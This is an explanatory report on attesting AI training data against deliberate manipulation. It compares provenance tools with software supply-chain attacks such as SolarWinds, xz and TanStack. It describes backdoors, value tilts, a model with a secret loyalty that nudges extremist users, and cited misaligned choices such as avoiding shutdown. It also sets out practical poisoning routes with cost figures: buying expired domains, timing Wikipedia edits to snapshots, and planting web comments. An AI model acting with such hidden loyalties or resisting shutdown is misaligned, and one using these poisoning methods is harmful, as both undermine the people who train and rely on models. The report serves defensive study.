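# Verifying that the data shaping an AI model's values was not deliberately manipulated

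## How training data shapes a model's values, and what a developer could attest

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time, using probabilities it learned from examples. Whether it leans towards one party's immigration policy or refuses a dangerous request depends largely on the text its developer trained it on and on judgements about good and bad answers that people or other models supplied, rather than on rules someone wrote down. Anyone who can add to or change that material can try to change how the model tends to behave. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wishes.

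A developer who wants to reassure others can publish an attestation, a signed statement about an artifact that others can check. For example, the developer could attest to who produced a dataset and from what inputs. How useful this is for verifying what shaped a model's values depends on how data gets into the model and who it comes from.

### From web page to base model

Training data begins with a crawl, in which a program fetches web pages in bulk. Most developers keep the later steps private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, published its whole process in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The institute started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Software extracted the readable text from the HTML, producing 252.6 billion documents. Filters then removed 84.6 per cent of them because they came from blocklisted spam or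 adult sites, were of extreme length, were full of symbols or repetition, or were not in English. Removing duplicates cut the remaining 39 billion or so to 9.7 billion.

None of these filters checks why someone wrote a page, and fluent, original propaganda of ordinary length would pass them all. Two steps might even help a propagandist. When pages are near-copies, the pipeline keeps the most recently crawled one, so a new copy with one altered paragraph could replace the original. A classifier also scores each page for quality, and the developers repeat the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. The classifier learned to judge quality partly from chatbot transcripts, so the writers of those transcripts have some influence over which pages are repeated most.

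The finished mix held 5.93 trillion tokens (word fragments), about 76 per cent from web pages and 7 per cent from code on GitHub, and anyone can publish a web page or a code repository. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict the next token in this mix. The Olmo developers followed it with a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens, more than half of them synthetic, meaning that other models generated or rewrote the text. The makers of those models can therefore also influence the data, intentionally or not.

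Pretraining text affects a model's dispositions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. They then had the models choose between two actions in a set of scenarios, where one action was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or grabbing resources. The baseline model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Training on synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up roughly 1 per cent of the tokens, lowered that rate to 9 per cent. The same quantity of documents about misbehaving AIs raised it to 51 per cent.

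The harmful effect was weaker than the beneficial one. It disappeared on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, and after further training the model that had shown it scored better than the baseline. The beneficial shift lasted. One per cent of this corpus is about five billion tokens, an amount a developer could supply more easily than an outsider.

Ordinary training data already leans politically. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training sets of three open model families in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* and found between 1.66 and 6.29 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Across eight policy issues, stances in the data correlated with the models' stances at 0.88. This correlation does not establish that the data caused the models' stances. Because such imbalance is ordinary, finding it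 in a corpus is not evidence that anyone arranged it.

### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Post-training data has fewer writers than pretraining data, and they are closer to the developer. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's list of non-public data sources for its Claude 4 models: third parties, data-labelling services, paid contractors, users who opted in, and Anthropic itself. For the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic also lists synthetic data from other models.

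Fine-tuning usually comes first. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce them. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured models' stances at intervals during fine-tuning and found that this stage sets most of the values a model later expresses. A small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, became much more neutral on immigration. Its probability of giving a neutral answer rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of the run. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, barely changed in neutrality and became more supportive of immigration. The paper attributes WildChat's effect to GPT-3.5's tendency to give noncommittal answers. If that is right, one company's choices about its own chatbot affected models that other people trained on the chatbot's transcripts.

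The next kind of data is preference data, which records which of two answers a human or a model judged better. Developers usually model these judgments by giving each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and setting the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. They can train a separate reward model to produce the scores, then train the assistant to give high-scoring answers without moving too far from its starting point. Alternatively, they can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and calculates the score from the assistant's own probabilities as r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that cancels in the comparison. Here π is the probability the assistant gives an answer, π_ref is the probability a frozen earlier copy gives it, and β is a scaling constant. Training then makes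 chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to that copy.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of the method, credits annotators with "enormous power" over how the resulting AI behaves. In practice, that power depends on the pairs of answers they compare. Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference datasets rarely shift a model's values, because the chosen and rejected answers express nearly the same ones. When they built pairs that differed in values, the model's values shifted. An annotator who only picks between answers therefore relies on the pairs already differing in values, while someone who writes the pairs can create that difference.

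When training data contains contrasting answers, a model can become more one-sided than the data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two demographic groups gave different majority answers, and mixed the answers in eleven proportions. On questions the training covered, models that answered directly became more one-sided than their data under every combination of methods tested. Further fine-tuning on a balanced mixture removed a lean that earlier fine-tuning had introduced, but DPO on the same mixture left most of it in place. Training on clean data later therefore does not guarantee that an earlier lean is removed.

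A reward model inherits some of its values from the pretrained model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version rated variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama version favored variants of "Freedom". The paper's own controlled training runs reproduced the broader pattern. A complete list of the preference data would not have revealed the cause of this difference.

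Many developers now replace some human judges with a model. In one well-known version, Constitutional AI, the developer writes a set of principles and a model judges answers against them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that this replaces the probability that a human prefers an answer with the probability that an AI does, and that a biased judge can distort the result. The people who influence the data at this stage are those who wrote the principles and everyone who shaped the judge.

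### What an attacker could plant

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models that otherwise wrote normally produce gibberish after a trigger string.

A value tilt is a planted shift in what a model favours or recommends that needs no trigger. For example, a model might portray the Chinese Communist Party favourably no matter who asks. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on defending AI systems against tampering, ranks this as the least concerning kind of subversion because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about political topics. This holds for a broad tilt on subjects evaluators think to test, but they cannot tell from the answers whether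 somebody planted the bias or the model picked it up from the web crawl.

A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group. Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a model with a narrow secret loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. It acts as a normal assistant until a user reveals extreme views that would benefit a certain politician if acted on, and then it encourages the user to act. They treat backdoors and loyalties as ends of a spectrum. A behaviour comes closer to a general loyalty as a wider range of circumstances triggers it and as the behaviour itself becomes less fixed.

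### Who might plant it, and who relies on the attestation

The easiest position for an attacker is that of an outsider who publishes on the web. Outsiders need no access to the developer, but they cannot control whether their pages survive filtering, and Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray". In this case, the developer is the one relying on an attestation, which is the crawler's record of what it fetched and when.

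A dishonest annotator, paid by the developer or a vendor, may rank answers to favor a cause. The vendor relies on the annotator's signed work, and the developer relies on the vendor's. A signature can show who ranked the answers, but not whether they ranked them sincerely.

A developer who buys training data relies on the vendor's word, so a reputable vendor that has been compromised can pass on altered data. Vendors can also carelessly expose information that helps attackers. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly from the labelling firm Surge AI, that was left in an open Google Drive folder. It listed sites that gig workers should use or avoid while helping to train Claude. An attacker who read it would have learned which sites to publish on to reach those workers. Banerjee and Aarne list credible assurance from vendors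 to buyers among the problems that still need research.

Employees with access to the data or the filters are better placed to manipulate the data than outsiders. Most post-training data is private, so poisoning it generally requires inside access, and an insider can study the filters and write material that passes them. The company's management and downstream customers both rely on its internal records. Requiring several people to approve each change to a dataset helps protect against an employee acting alone.

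A developer's signed statement about its training data does not protect against the developer itself. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls and might want a model loyal to them. In that case, customers, regulators and the public would be relying on a statement signed by the adversary. They need evidence they can check without trusting the signer. A proof of training data aims to provide this through a protocol in which a trainer convinces a verifier which data produced a given set of model weights.

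### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

The basic tools for attesting data are older than language models, and frameworks for attesting software use them too. A hash function turns any file into a short, fixed-length string. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Anyone who kept a file's original hash can detect a change to the file, provided that nobody can construct a different file with the same hash.

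A Merkle tree extends this to a whole corpus. Take four documents, A, B, C and D, where C is the word "hello". Hash each one, join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, then join the two results and hash again:

root = H( H( H(A) + H(B) ) + H( H(C) + H(D) ) )

Here H is the hash function and + means joining end to end. Capitalising the h in document C changes its hash, which changes the hash of the C–D pair, which changes the root. The root is a short string that depends on every character of the corpus. To show that C belongs to the corpus, a developer need only reveal C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. For the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, such a proof would take about 32 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte.

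A digital signature ties the root to a signer. The developer signs the root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed this exact root. RAND's *Data Provenance* likewise describes using hashes for integrity and signatures for authentication. IC3's *AI Data Security*, a joint government information sheet, recommends using signatures and tracking provenance, the record of where data came from and what happened to it. The root covers only the data in the tree, so it doesn't change if a trainer adds an unlisted batch during training.

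### Four claims about one article

Suppose a government pays for an article on what looks like a local news site. The article is fluent, contains nothing a fact-checker would catch, and argues that the country's elections are fair. A crawler fetches it and records the text, URL and time. The developer puts the article into a Merkle tree with the rest of the corpus, signs the root, and trains on exactly that corpus.

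The integrity claim, that the data has not changed since somebody recorded it, holds because the hash still matches. The origin claim, that the data came from the stated source, also holds because the article did come from that address. The completeness claim, that the developer trained the model on the declared data and nothing else, is assumed to hold, though it is by far the hardest of the three to establish. If 250 documents can install a backdoor, an inventory that is 99.99 per cent complete could easily omit that many. The inventory would also have to cover the base model that the reward model was built on, and any model that judged answers.

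The benign-content claim, that nobody wrote or selected the data to tilt the model, is false. Checking the hash, the signature or the inventory would not reveal this, because the article's text does not show why it was written. A sincere columnist could have written the same text, and that file would have the same hash.

Vetting articles one at a time is also not enough, because the claim covers how articles were selected as well as how they were written. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, every training answer matched the real majority view of some group of survey respondents. The proportion of answers from each group alone determined which group's views the model's answers matched.

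## What software supply-chain defences guarantee and how they have failed

A software supply chain is the series of steps that turns source code, the text programmers write, into a product people install. Most programs also include packages written by people their developers have never met. Attackers have exploited this for decades, and proposals for attesting training data borrow heavily from the defences programmers built in response.

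The four claims about the article also apply to software packages. Integrity and origin mean the same as before. Completeness means whoever built the package used only the declared source code. Benign content means nobody wrote the code to do harm.

### What each defence shows

Code signing attaches a digital signature to a program. The signature is evidence of the program's origin only if users know whose key made it and nobody has stolen that key. Sigstore, a project that provides signing tools, points out that after a theft the developer has to distribute a new key and convince users that it does not come from the attacker.

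What a signature guarantees also depends on who signs. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) contrasts Linux distributions with registries for individual programming languages. Debian, a Linux distribution, builds programs on its own machines from source that vetted packagers upload, then signs the result. Registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python) accept packages from anyone with an account, and the developer may have built the package on a laptop. A registry's signature on such a package shows only that the package matches what was uploaded, so a thief who uploads with a stolen token gets the same signature as the real developer.

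A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. When a component is reported compromised, a company can search its lists to find which products contain it. The list alone does not prove that it is accurate. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, compares the list to the ingredient label on food and its own rules to the food-safety standards that make the label credible.

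Signing each component still leaves gaps between the steps in the supply chain. In one attack on Linux Mint, intruders on a web server redirected downloads to a modified disk image, although every package inside the image carried a signature. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) presents a framework designed to close such gaps. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps, who may perform each, and which files should pass between them. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files. The user's software then checks that the right parties signed and that each step started with exactly the files the previous one produced.

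In the paper's example, one person tags the source code, a second builds it and a third packages it. If somebody swaps the program between building and packaging, its hash changes and the check fails. The owner can also require several parties to perform the same step and agree on the result. Torres-Arias and colleagues estimated that their deployments could address 83 to 100 per cent of the historical attacks they studied. The scheme depends on the owner's key being safe. It also can't detect a dishonest authorised builder, who can sign an accurate record of a malicious output.

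SLSA grades how far users can trust the record of a build. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A record of how the build happened | Catches mistakes, but forging the record is trivial |
| L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

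SLSA's separate *Source* track requires, at its highest level, that two trusted people agree to every change to the source code. Neither track protects users from an organisation that deliberately produces malicious software, and a package's level does not cover its dependencies. An earlier version of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* also lists two weaknesses of review that SLSA did not address: a reviewer may approve a change without reading it, or may read a harmful change and not notice the harm. An organisation can require more reviewers in case two trusted people collude, but each additional reviewer helps less.

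Sigstore replaces long-lived keys with short-lived certificates tied to an account, and records every signature in a public transparency log called Rekor. The log is an append-only Merkle tree, so anyone who keeps an earlier root can detect a deletion. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature guarantees that the signer logged in with a particular identity at a particular time, but not that the signer was the account's rightful owner or that the software is any good. The log helps the owner discover misuse only if somebody monitors it.

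Reproducible builds let people check whether a program was built from its stated source. Developers remove anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps, so that everyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Several parties can then build the program independently and compare hashes. If the hashes match, a single compromised build machine probably did not alter the file. The comparison will not detect harmful code in the source itself, or code added by a compromised tool that every party used.

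### One package from commit to install

Suppose Alice maintains a small JavaScript package on the code-hosting site GitHub. She proposes a change and a colleague approves it. The version-control system Git stores the new state of the project as a commit, whose identifier is a hash that depends on the project's files and history.

Alice then starts a release. GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts called workflows on GitHub's machines, fetches the commit, installs the required tools, runs the tests and packs the files. GitHub also gives the workflow a short-lived identity token that identifies its repository and workflow. npm accepts this token in place of a password, which is called trusted publishing.

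The workflow creates a new key pair and sends the public key and an identity token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate linking the key to Alice's workflow. The workflow then signs a provenance attestation with the private key. Such an attestation contains the repository and commit, details of the workflow, and how the package was built, according to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*. Rekor logs the signature and returns a signed timestamp. npm stores the attestation with the package and adds its own signed statement that it published this version.

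Bob now installs the package. A full check would compare the hash of his download with the attested hash, then confirm that the certificate came from Sigstore, that it was valid when the workflow signed, and that it belongs to Alice's repository. Bob needs to know in advance which repository to expect. Otherwise, he could accept an attacker's package that has valid provenance from a different repository.

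Most installation tools check less than this. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested 25 of them against a simulated compromised server that added malware to popular packages. Only two, Go and vcpkg, verified the integrity of every package they downloaded, and only Go verified signatures by default. npm's own tool needs extra configuration to check signatures. It compares hashes if Bob's project has a lockfile, which records the hashes of packages from an earlier installation. A lockfile protects Bob from later substitutions, but if his first download was malicious, it records the malicious version as the correct one.

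### Attacks on the build and on trust

In 2020, attackers who had broken into the software company SolarWinds installed a program on the machine that built Orion, its network-management product. When a build began, the program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original afterwards. Developers inspecting the source repository would not have found the backdoor. SolarWinds signed the resulting software as usual and distributed it from March, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The US government attributed the operation to Russian intelligence.

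The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor that December while investigating a breach of its own systems. The signature was valid and the updates came from SolarWinds, so the integrity and origin claims were true. The completeness claim was false because the build used a file that was not in the declared source. An independent rebuild from the repository would have produced a different program. SLSA cites the case as a reason for stricter requirements on build platforms.

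The attack on xz Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux distributions, came from one of its maintainers. An account named Jia Tan began contributing useful patches in late 2021. Other accounts, probably allied with it, complained that the project's then only maintainer was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan gained his trust and was soon publishing releases.

In February and March 2024, Jia Tan, a maintainer of the compression software XZ Utils, released two versions with a backdoor. On affected systems, it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the server that handles remote logins. The malicious code was inside a binary archive. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) notes that neither people nor tools can easily review such files. A script that activated the code was in the release files but not in the public repository. Andres Freund,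 a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in late March after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. Most Linux distributions had not yet included the affected versions in their stable releases.

Building from the public repository would have left out the activating script, but a maintainer with Jia Tan's access could have tried to add the script there too. The more fundamental failure was in the claim that the content was benign. The signature came from an authorised maintainer, and nothing in the account's years of useful work distinguished it from a sincere volunteer's. A dishonest annotator or data vendor could build a good record in the same way.

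### Moved labels and stolen accounts

In March 2025, attackers exploited a weakness in how developers identify packages. They took over tj-actions/changed-files, a component that more than 23,000 GitHub repositories used in their workflows. They then moved its version tags, the labels developers use to select a release, to a malicious commit. Projects that used existing tags received the malicious code, which printed their passwords and access tokens into build logs. The security company StepSecurity noticed the attack when its monitoring tool recorded an unexpected network connection.

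The integrity claim had failed for anyone relying on a tag, because the same tag now pointed to different content. Projects that requested the component by its commit hash were largely safe. SLSA's source rules require organisations to stop people from moving or deleting tags.

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through more than 500 npm packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the malware searched the machine for credentials and used any npm token it found to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages. Outside developers and security companies noticed the suspicious releases. npm had correctly identified the account behind each upload, but the accounts' owners had not made the uploads, so users could not rely on the account name to establish who had published a release.

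Trusted publishing reduces this risk, because there is no long-lived token to steal. The next year's attackers went after the workflows instead.

### Malware with valid provenance

TanStack publishes widely used JavaScript packages. On 10 May 2026, an attacker copied one of its repositories and proposed a seemingly harmless change to the original. One TanStack workflow ran code from outside proposals with the main repository's privileges. The attacker's code used those privileges to plant files in a shared cache, where workflows keep downloaded packages to save time.

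The next day, the maintainers merged unrelated changes, and the release workflow loaded the planted files. The files read the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish to npm. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the attacker published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. The malware stole credentials and spread to packages from other organisations. SLSA's own analysis of the attack (2026) put the total at more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

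Every malicious TanStack package carried valid provenance with the correct repository, workflow and branch. The packages did come from TanStack's usual pipeline, so a user who checked this would have accepted them. The completeness claim was false because the planted files were an undeclared input.

Some reports said the packages met SLSA's highest build level. The SLSA project replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2, which does not require isolation between builds. A platform at L3 would have prevented the cache poisoning. This is a fair defence of the standard, but it also means the provenance most npm users can get today did not protect against an attack on the pipeline itself. An independent rebuilder would not have shared TanStack's cache, so its package would have differed from the poisoned one.

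Outside researchers spotted the malware within about 20 minutes. TanStack acknowledged that the malware could have gone unnoticed for much longer if it had not accidentally broken the project's tests. Both workflow runs that published the packages had failed, and SLSA suggests alerting developers whenever a failed run publishes something. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intrusion spread downstream to the company's GitHub environment but did not reach its customers' production systems.

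In June, GitHub changed two of the defaults that made such attacks easy. GitHub (2026) announced that its standard tool for fetching code now refuses common ways of running unreviewed outside code with full privileges. *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (GitHub, 2026) reports that workflows outsiders can trigger can no longer write to the main branch's cache.

Even a perfectly isolated build would not have stopped an attack on Red Hat that same month, because the malicious code entered through the source repository. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, reports that attackers took over an employee's GitHub account and pushed malicious commits that bypassed code review. They then triggered the company's real workflows, which published at least 32 compromised packages with valid provenance. The commits were orphans, with no connection to the project's earlier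 history. A verifier that accepted only commits from the main branch could have rejected them, and a rule requiring two people to approve each change could also have blocked them.

Further cases followed in the autumn. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised npm package with valid provenance. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw in trusted publishing itself. Nesbitt explains that npm had tied the right to publish to a repository's name rather than to its permanent identifier. npm has since tightened its rules.

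Provenance records can help investigators after an attack. When attackers compromised the Python project Ultralytics in December 2024 by poisoning a build cache, the first malicious releases had valid provenance attestations, so investigators could conclude that the malware had entered through the source or the build rather than through a stolen password. A second batch of malicious releases had no attestations, which pointed to an old upload token that the project had never revoked. A developer who kept similar records for training data could trace a suspicious document to its supplier and find everything else that supplier had delivered.

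### Thompson's compiler and models that write training data

The attacks on SolarWinds and TanStack corrupted the software during the build and left its source code clean. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an extreme version of this kind of attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code into instructions a machine can run, and an earlier version of the compiler usually translates the compiler's own source code.

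Thompson's malicious compiler recognises two programs. When it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password. When it compiles the compiler's own source, it adds both tricks to the new copy, even if that source is clean. The attacker can therefore delete every malicious line from the source and the backdoor will still pass from each compiler to the next, so reading all the source code will never reveal it.

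The computer scientist David Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling, which he published in 2005 and proved formally in 2009. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code and T an unrelated compiler. Writing X(s) for the file that compiler X produces from s, the test is:

B = T(s)

C = B(s)

The checker then compares C with A. B will not match A byte for byte, because T generates instructions differently. But if T has no backdoor, B behaves as s specifies, so C is what a clean copy of the compiler would produce from s. C and A will therefore be identical if A also has no backdoor and was produced by compiling s with itself, and they will differ if A contains Thompson's backdoor.

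The test requires compilation to be deterministic and T to contain no backdoor that affects this source. T can otherwise be slow and crude, since its peculiarities disappear in the second step. A match shows only that A corresponds to s, so somebody still has to read s to check that it is harmless.

A teacher model, which generates training data for another model, can play a role similar to that of Thompson's compiler. Its dispositions are in its weights, so reading its training code won't reveal them. It may pass them to a student model through the examples it writes, sometimes even when those examples look unrelated. If the student later writes training data for its own successor, a planted disposition could persist after the original teacher is no longer used.

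Wheeler's test does not carry over directly to training a student on a teacher's answers. The test relies on a compiler's source code determining what the compiler should do, so that honest compilers turn the code into equivalent programs. Two honest teachers given the same prompts would write different answers and produce students with different values, because the prompts do not determine what the answers should be. A second round of training would not reliably remove those differences, as Christian and colleagues found with reward models, so a mismatch between students would not be evidence of tampering.

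A weaker statistical version might still help. A developer could have several unrelated teacher models answer the same prompts, train a student model on each teacher's answers and compare the students' views. If only one student favours a particular politician, its teacher deserves investigation. The method depends on the teachers being independent, and teachers that learned from the same web pages or the same chatbot's transcripts might share a bias. The developer would also have to think to ask about that politician.

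Reproducible builds have a closer counterpart in synthetic data generation. A developer could fix the teacher model, prompts, random seed and computing environment, then regenerate a dataset and check that it matches the original. Protocols that replay training steps extend the same idea to the model's weights. A matching dataset would confirm that the data came from that teacher, but it would not show whether someone had planted a bias in the teacher.

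### From source code to a training corpus

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that applies these defences to language models. Before a dataset, pretrained model or software package enters a training environment, the gate checks signed claims tied to its hash. The claims about training cover the code, settings and hardware, the identity and version of the data, and how the developer sampled it. Others cover the file format, any embedded code and the results of security scans. The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and records why.

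In one example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public hub, in a file format that allows hidden code to run when the model loads. The gate quarantines the model until somebody supplies a signature or repackages it safely. If the team runs the model in an isolated environment and it tries to contact an outside server, the gate can block it.

This gate would stop some common attacks on packages and model files, but Tan and colleagues have so far published only its design and a test plan. They acknowledge that scanning cannot fully detect subtle backdoors. They plan to measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's policies. A backdoored model without provenance would count as covered because the gate quarantines it for missing evidence. The test would not measure the more worrying case of a backdoored model with complete and accurate provenance.

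The millions of authors behind a web corpus also don't sign their work, so a gate that required their signatures would quarantine nearly the whole web. The practical alternative is for the crawler's operator to sign the dataset, but then the government-funded article about elections would pass with complete and valid records. Signatures from authors would not help much in that case either, since propagandists can sign their work too.

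One of SLSA's principles is "Trust code, not individuals", on the grounds that code stays the same and people can analyse it. Reviewers miss things, as they did with the xz Utils backdoor, but they can often work out what a line of code will do. A sentence in a corpus affects a model through billions of small adjustments to its weights, and the effect depends on everything else in the training data, so nobody can yet predict that effect by reading the sentence. Checking the data therefore still depends on judging the people who wrote and selected it.

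Pretraining data is too large for people to read, even superficially. At ten seconds per document, one reviewer working 2,000 hours a year would need about 5,400 years to read Olmo 3's pretraining mix, and SLSA's highest source level requires two people. Software methods suit post-training data better because there is much less of it. The developer also pays most of the people who write it, so it can require signatures and have a second person review each batch.

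Rebuilding a model is also harder than rebuilding a program. Independent parties can often compile a program in minutes or hours, but repeating a large training run takes an enormous amount of computing, and small differences in the order of calculations can change the resulting weights. Even an exact match would show only that the declared data produced the model, not what the model learned from that data.

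The largest practical difference between software and training data is how hard it is to repair the damage once somebody finds the problem. TanStack marked the bad versions as unsafe, npm removed the files, and users could install clean ones. SLSA warns that deleting something from a code repository may leave copies in backups and on developers' machines. Deleting a document from a corpus leaves its effect in every model already trained on it, and experiments by Liu and colleagues showed that further training on clean data may not remove that effect. The surest remedy is to return to a copy of the model from before it saw the document and retrain without it. For a document from early in pretraining, that means repeating almost the entire run and all of the post-training. Any other model that learned from the affected model's output might also need retraining.

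## Measurements of how outside text reaches training corpora

Planted text is hard to remove after training, so it matters how easily an outsider can plant it. The outsider has to get text onto a page that a crawler will fetch, and the text then has to survive extraction and filtering. Researchers have measured both steps on open datasets because companies that run their own AI crawlers rarely publish what they fetch or keep.

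### Expired domains

Some datasets are too large or too legally risky to distribute as files. Their maintainers publish a list of links instead, and each user downloads the content. LAION-400M, for example, pairs about 400 million image links with captions. The content behind a link can change after the maintainer records the link, and anyone can buy a website's domain name once its owner stops paying for it.

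In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of ten web-scale datasets an attacker could control by buying expired domains. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

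The researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests they received. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they served an error message instead of images. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used the attack, and found none.

Dataset maintainers can stop this attack by publishing the hash of each file as first collected. The user's software then discards any download that doesn't match, including anything a domain's new owner has substituted. The maintainers of six datasets published hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. However, LAION-400M's hashes were optional, and three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had none.

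Maintainers have a reason to leave hash checks optional. Websites resize, crop and re-encode their images, which changes the hashes. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset called CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would therefore discard 62 per cent of the remaining images, even though the researchers had found no attack on that dataset. Using perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when an image changes slightly, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match a perceptual hash.

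A hash also gives no protection if the page was already malicious when the crawler first visited, because it records the malicious version as the correct one. Most web text used for pretraining is exposed in this way. Common Crawl distributes the pages themselves, so a domain's later sale doesn't affect an existing copy. But Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody has a trusted earlier version of the web to compare the crawl with.

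### Edits timed to Wikipedia snapshots

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site and publishes complete snapshots instead, twice a month for the English edition. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but if a malicious edit is live when the snapshot program reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot permanently, and anyone who trains on the snapshot also trains on the edit.

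Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can predict when the snapshot program will reach a given article. The program works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the time it took to reach an article in the last snapshot is a good estimate for the next. Their predictions were usually accurate to within about half an hour. They also found that, over 18 months of edits, about 32 per cent of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

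From these figures they estimated that an attacker who edited every English article once, at the best moment, would get malicious text into the copies of 6.5 per cent of them. Among the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2 per cent and the highest 25.3 per cent. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. The researchers made no edits and acknowledge that Wikipedia's rate limits and bans would stop anyone from editing on this scale. Those defences would be less of an obstacle to a patient attacker targeting a few hundred articles.

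Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, which by the paper's estimate would protect about 90 per cent of them from a randomly timed edit. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any reversions trusted editors make in that time. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report that Wikimedia adopted either change. Both defences rely on volunteers recognising a bad edit, and a well-sourced paragraph that presents only one side of a dispute might stay up for years.

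### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies comment sections elsewhere on the web, which let strangers add text to pages they don't own. Its method, HalfLife, multiplies the probabilities that a page takes comments, that text extraction keeps the comment, and that the filters keep the page.

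The researchers sampled 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025 and detected comments on 3.4 per cent of them. To avoid spamming real sites, they replaced existing comments in the archived copies with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then extracted the text with Resiliparse, the software used for Olmo 3, and 71.9 per cent of the planted comments remained in the output.

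Olmo 3's filters removed most of the remaining pages. Rules about length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8 per cent, the English-language filters passed 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1 per cent of what was left. Together these come to about 5.5 per cent. The overall chance of inclusion is therefore:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13 per cent

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could install a simple backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would need:

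250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts

An attempt here means visiting a random page from the crawl, and about 97 per cent of those pages have no comments. An attacker's program could post only on pages that have comments, which would take only 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 comments. Spammers with automated tools could easily post that many.

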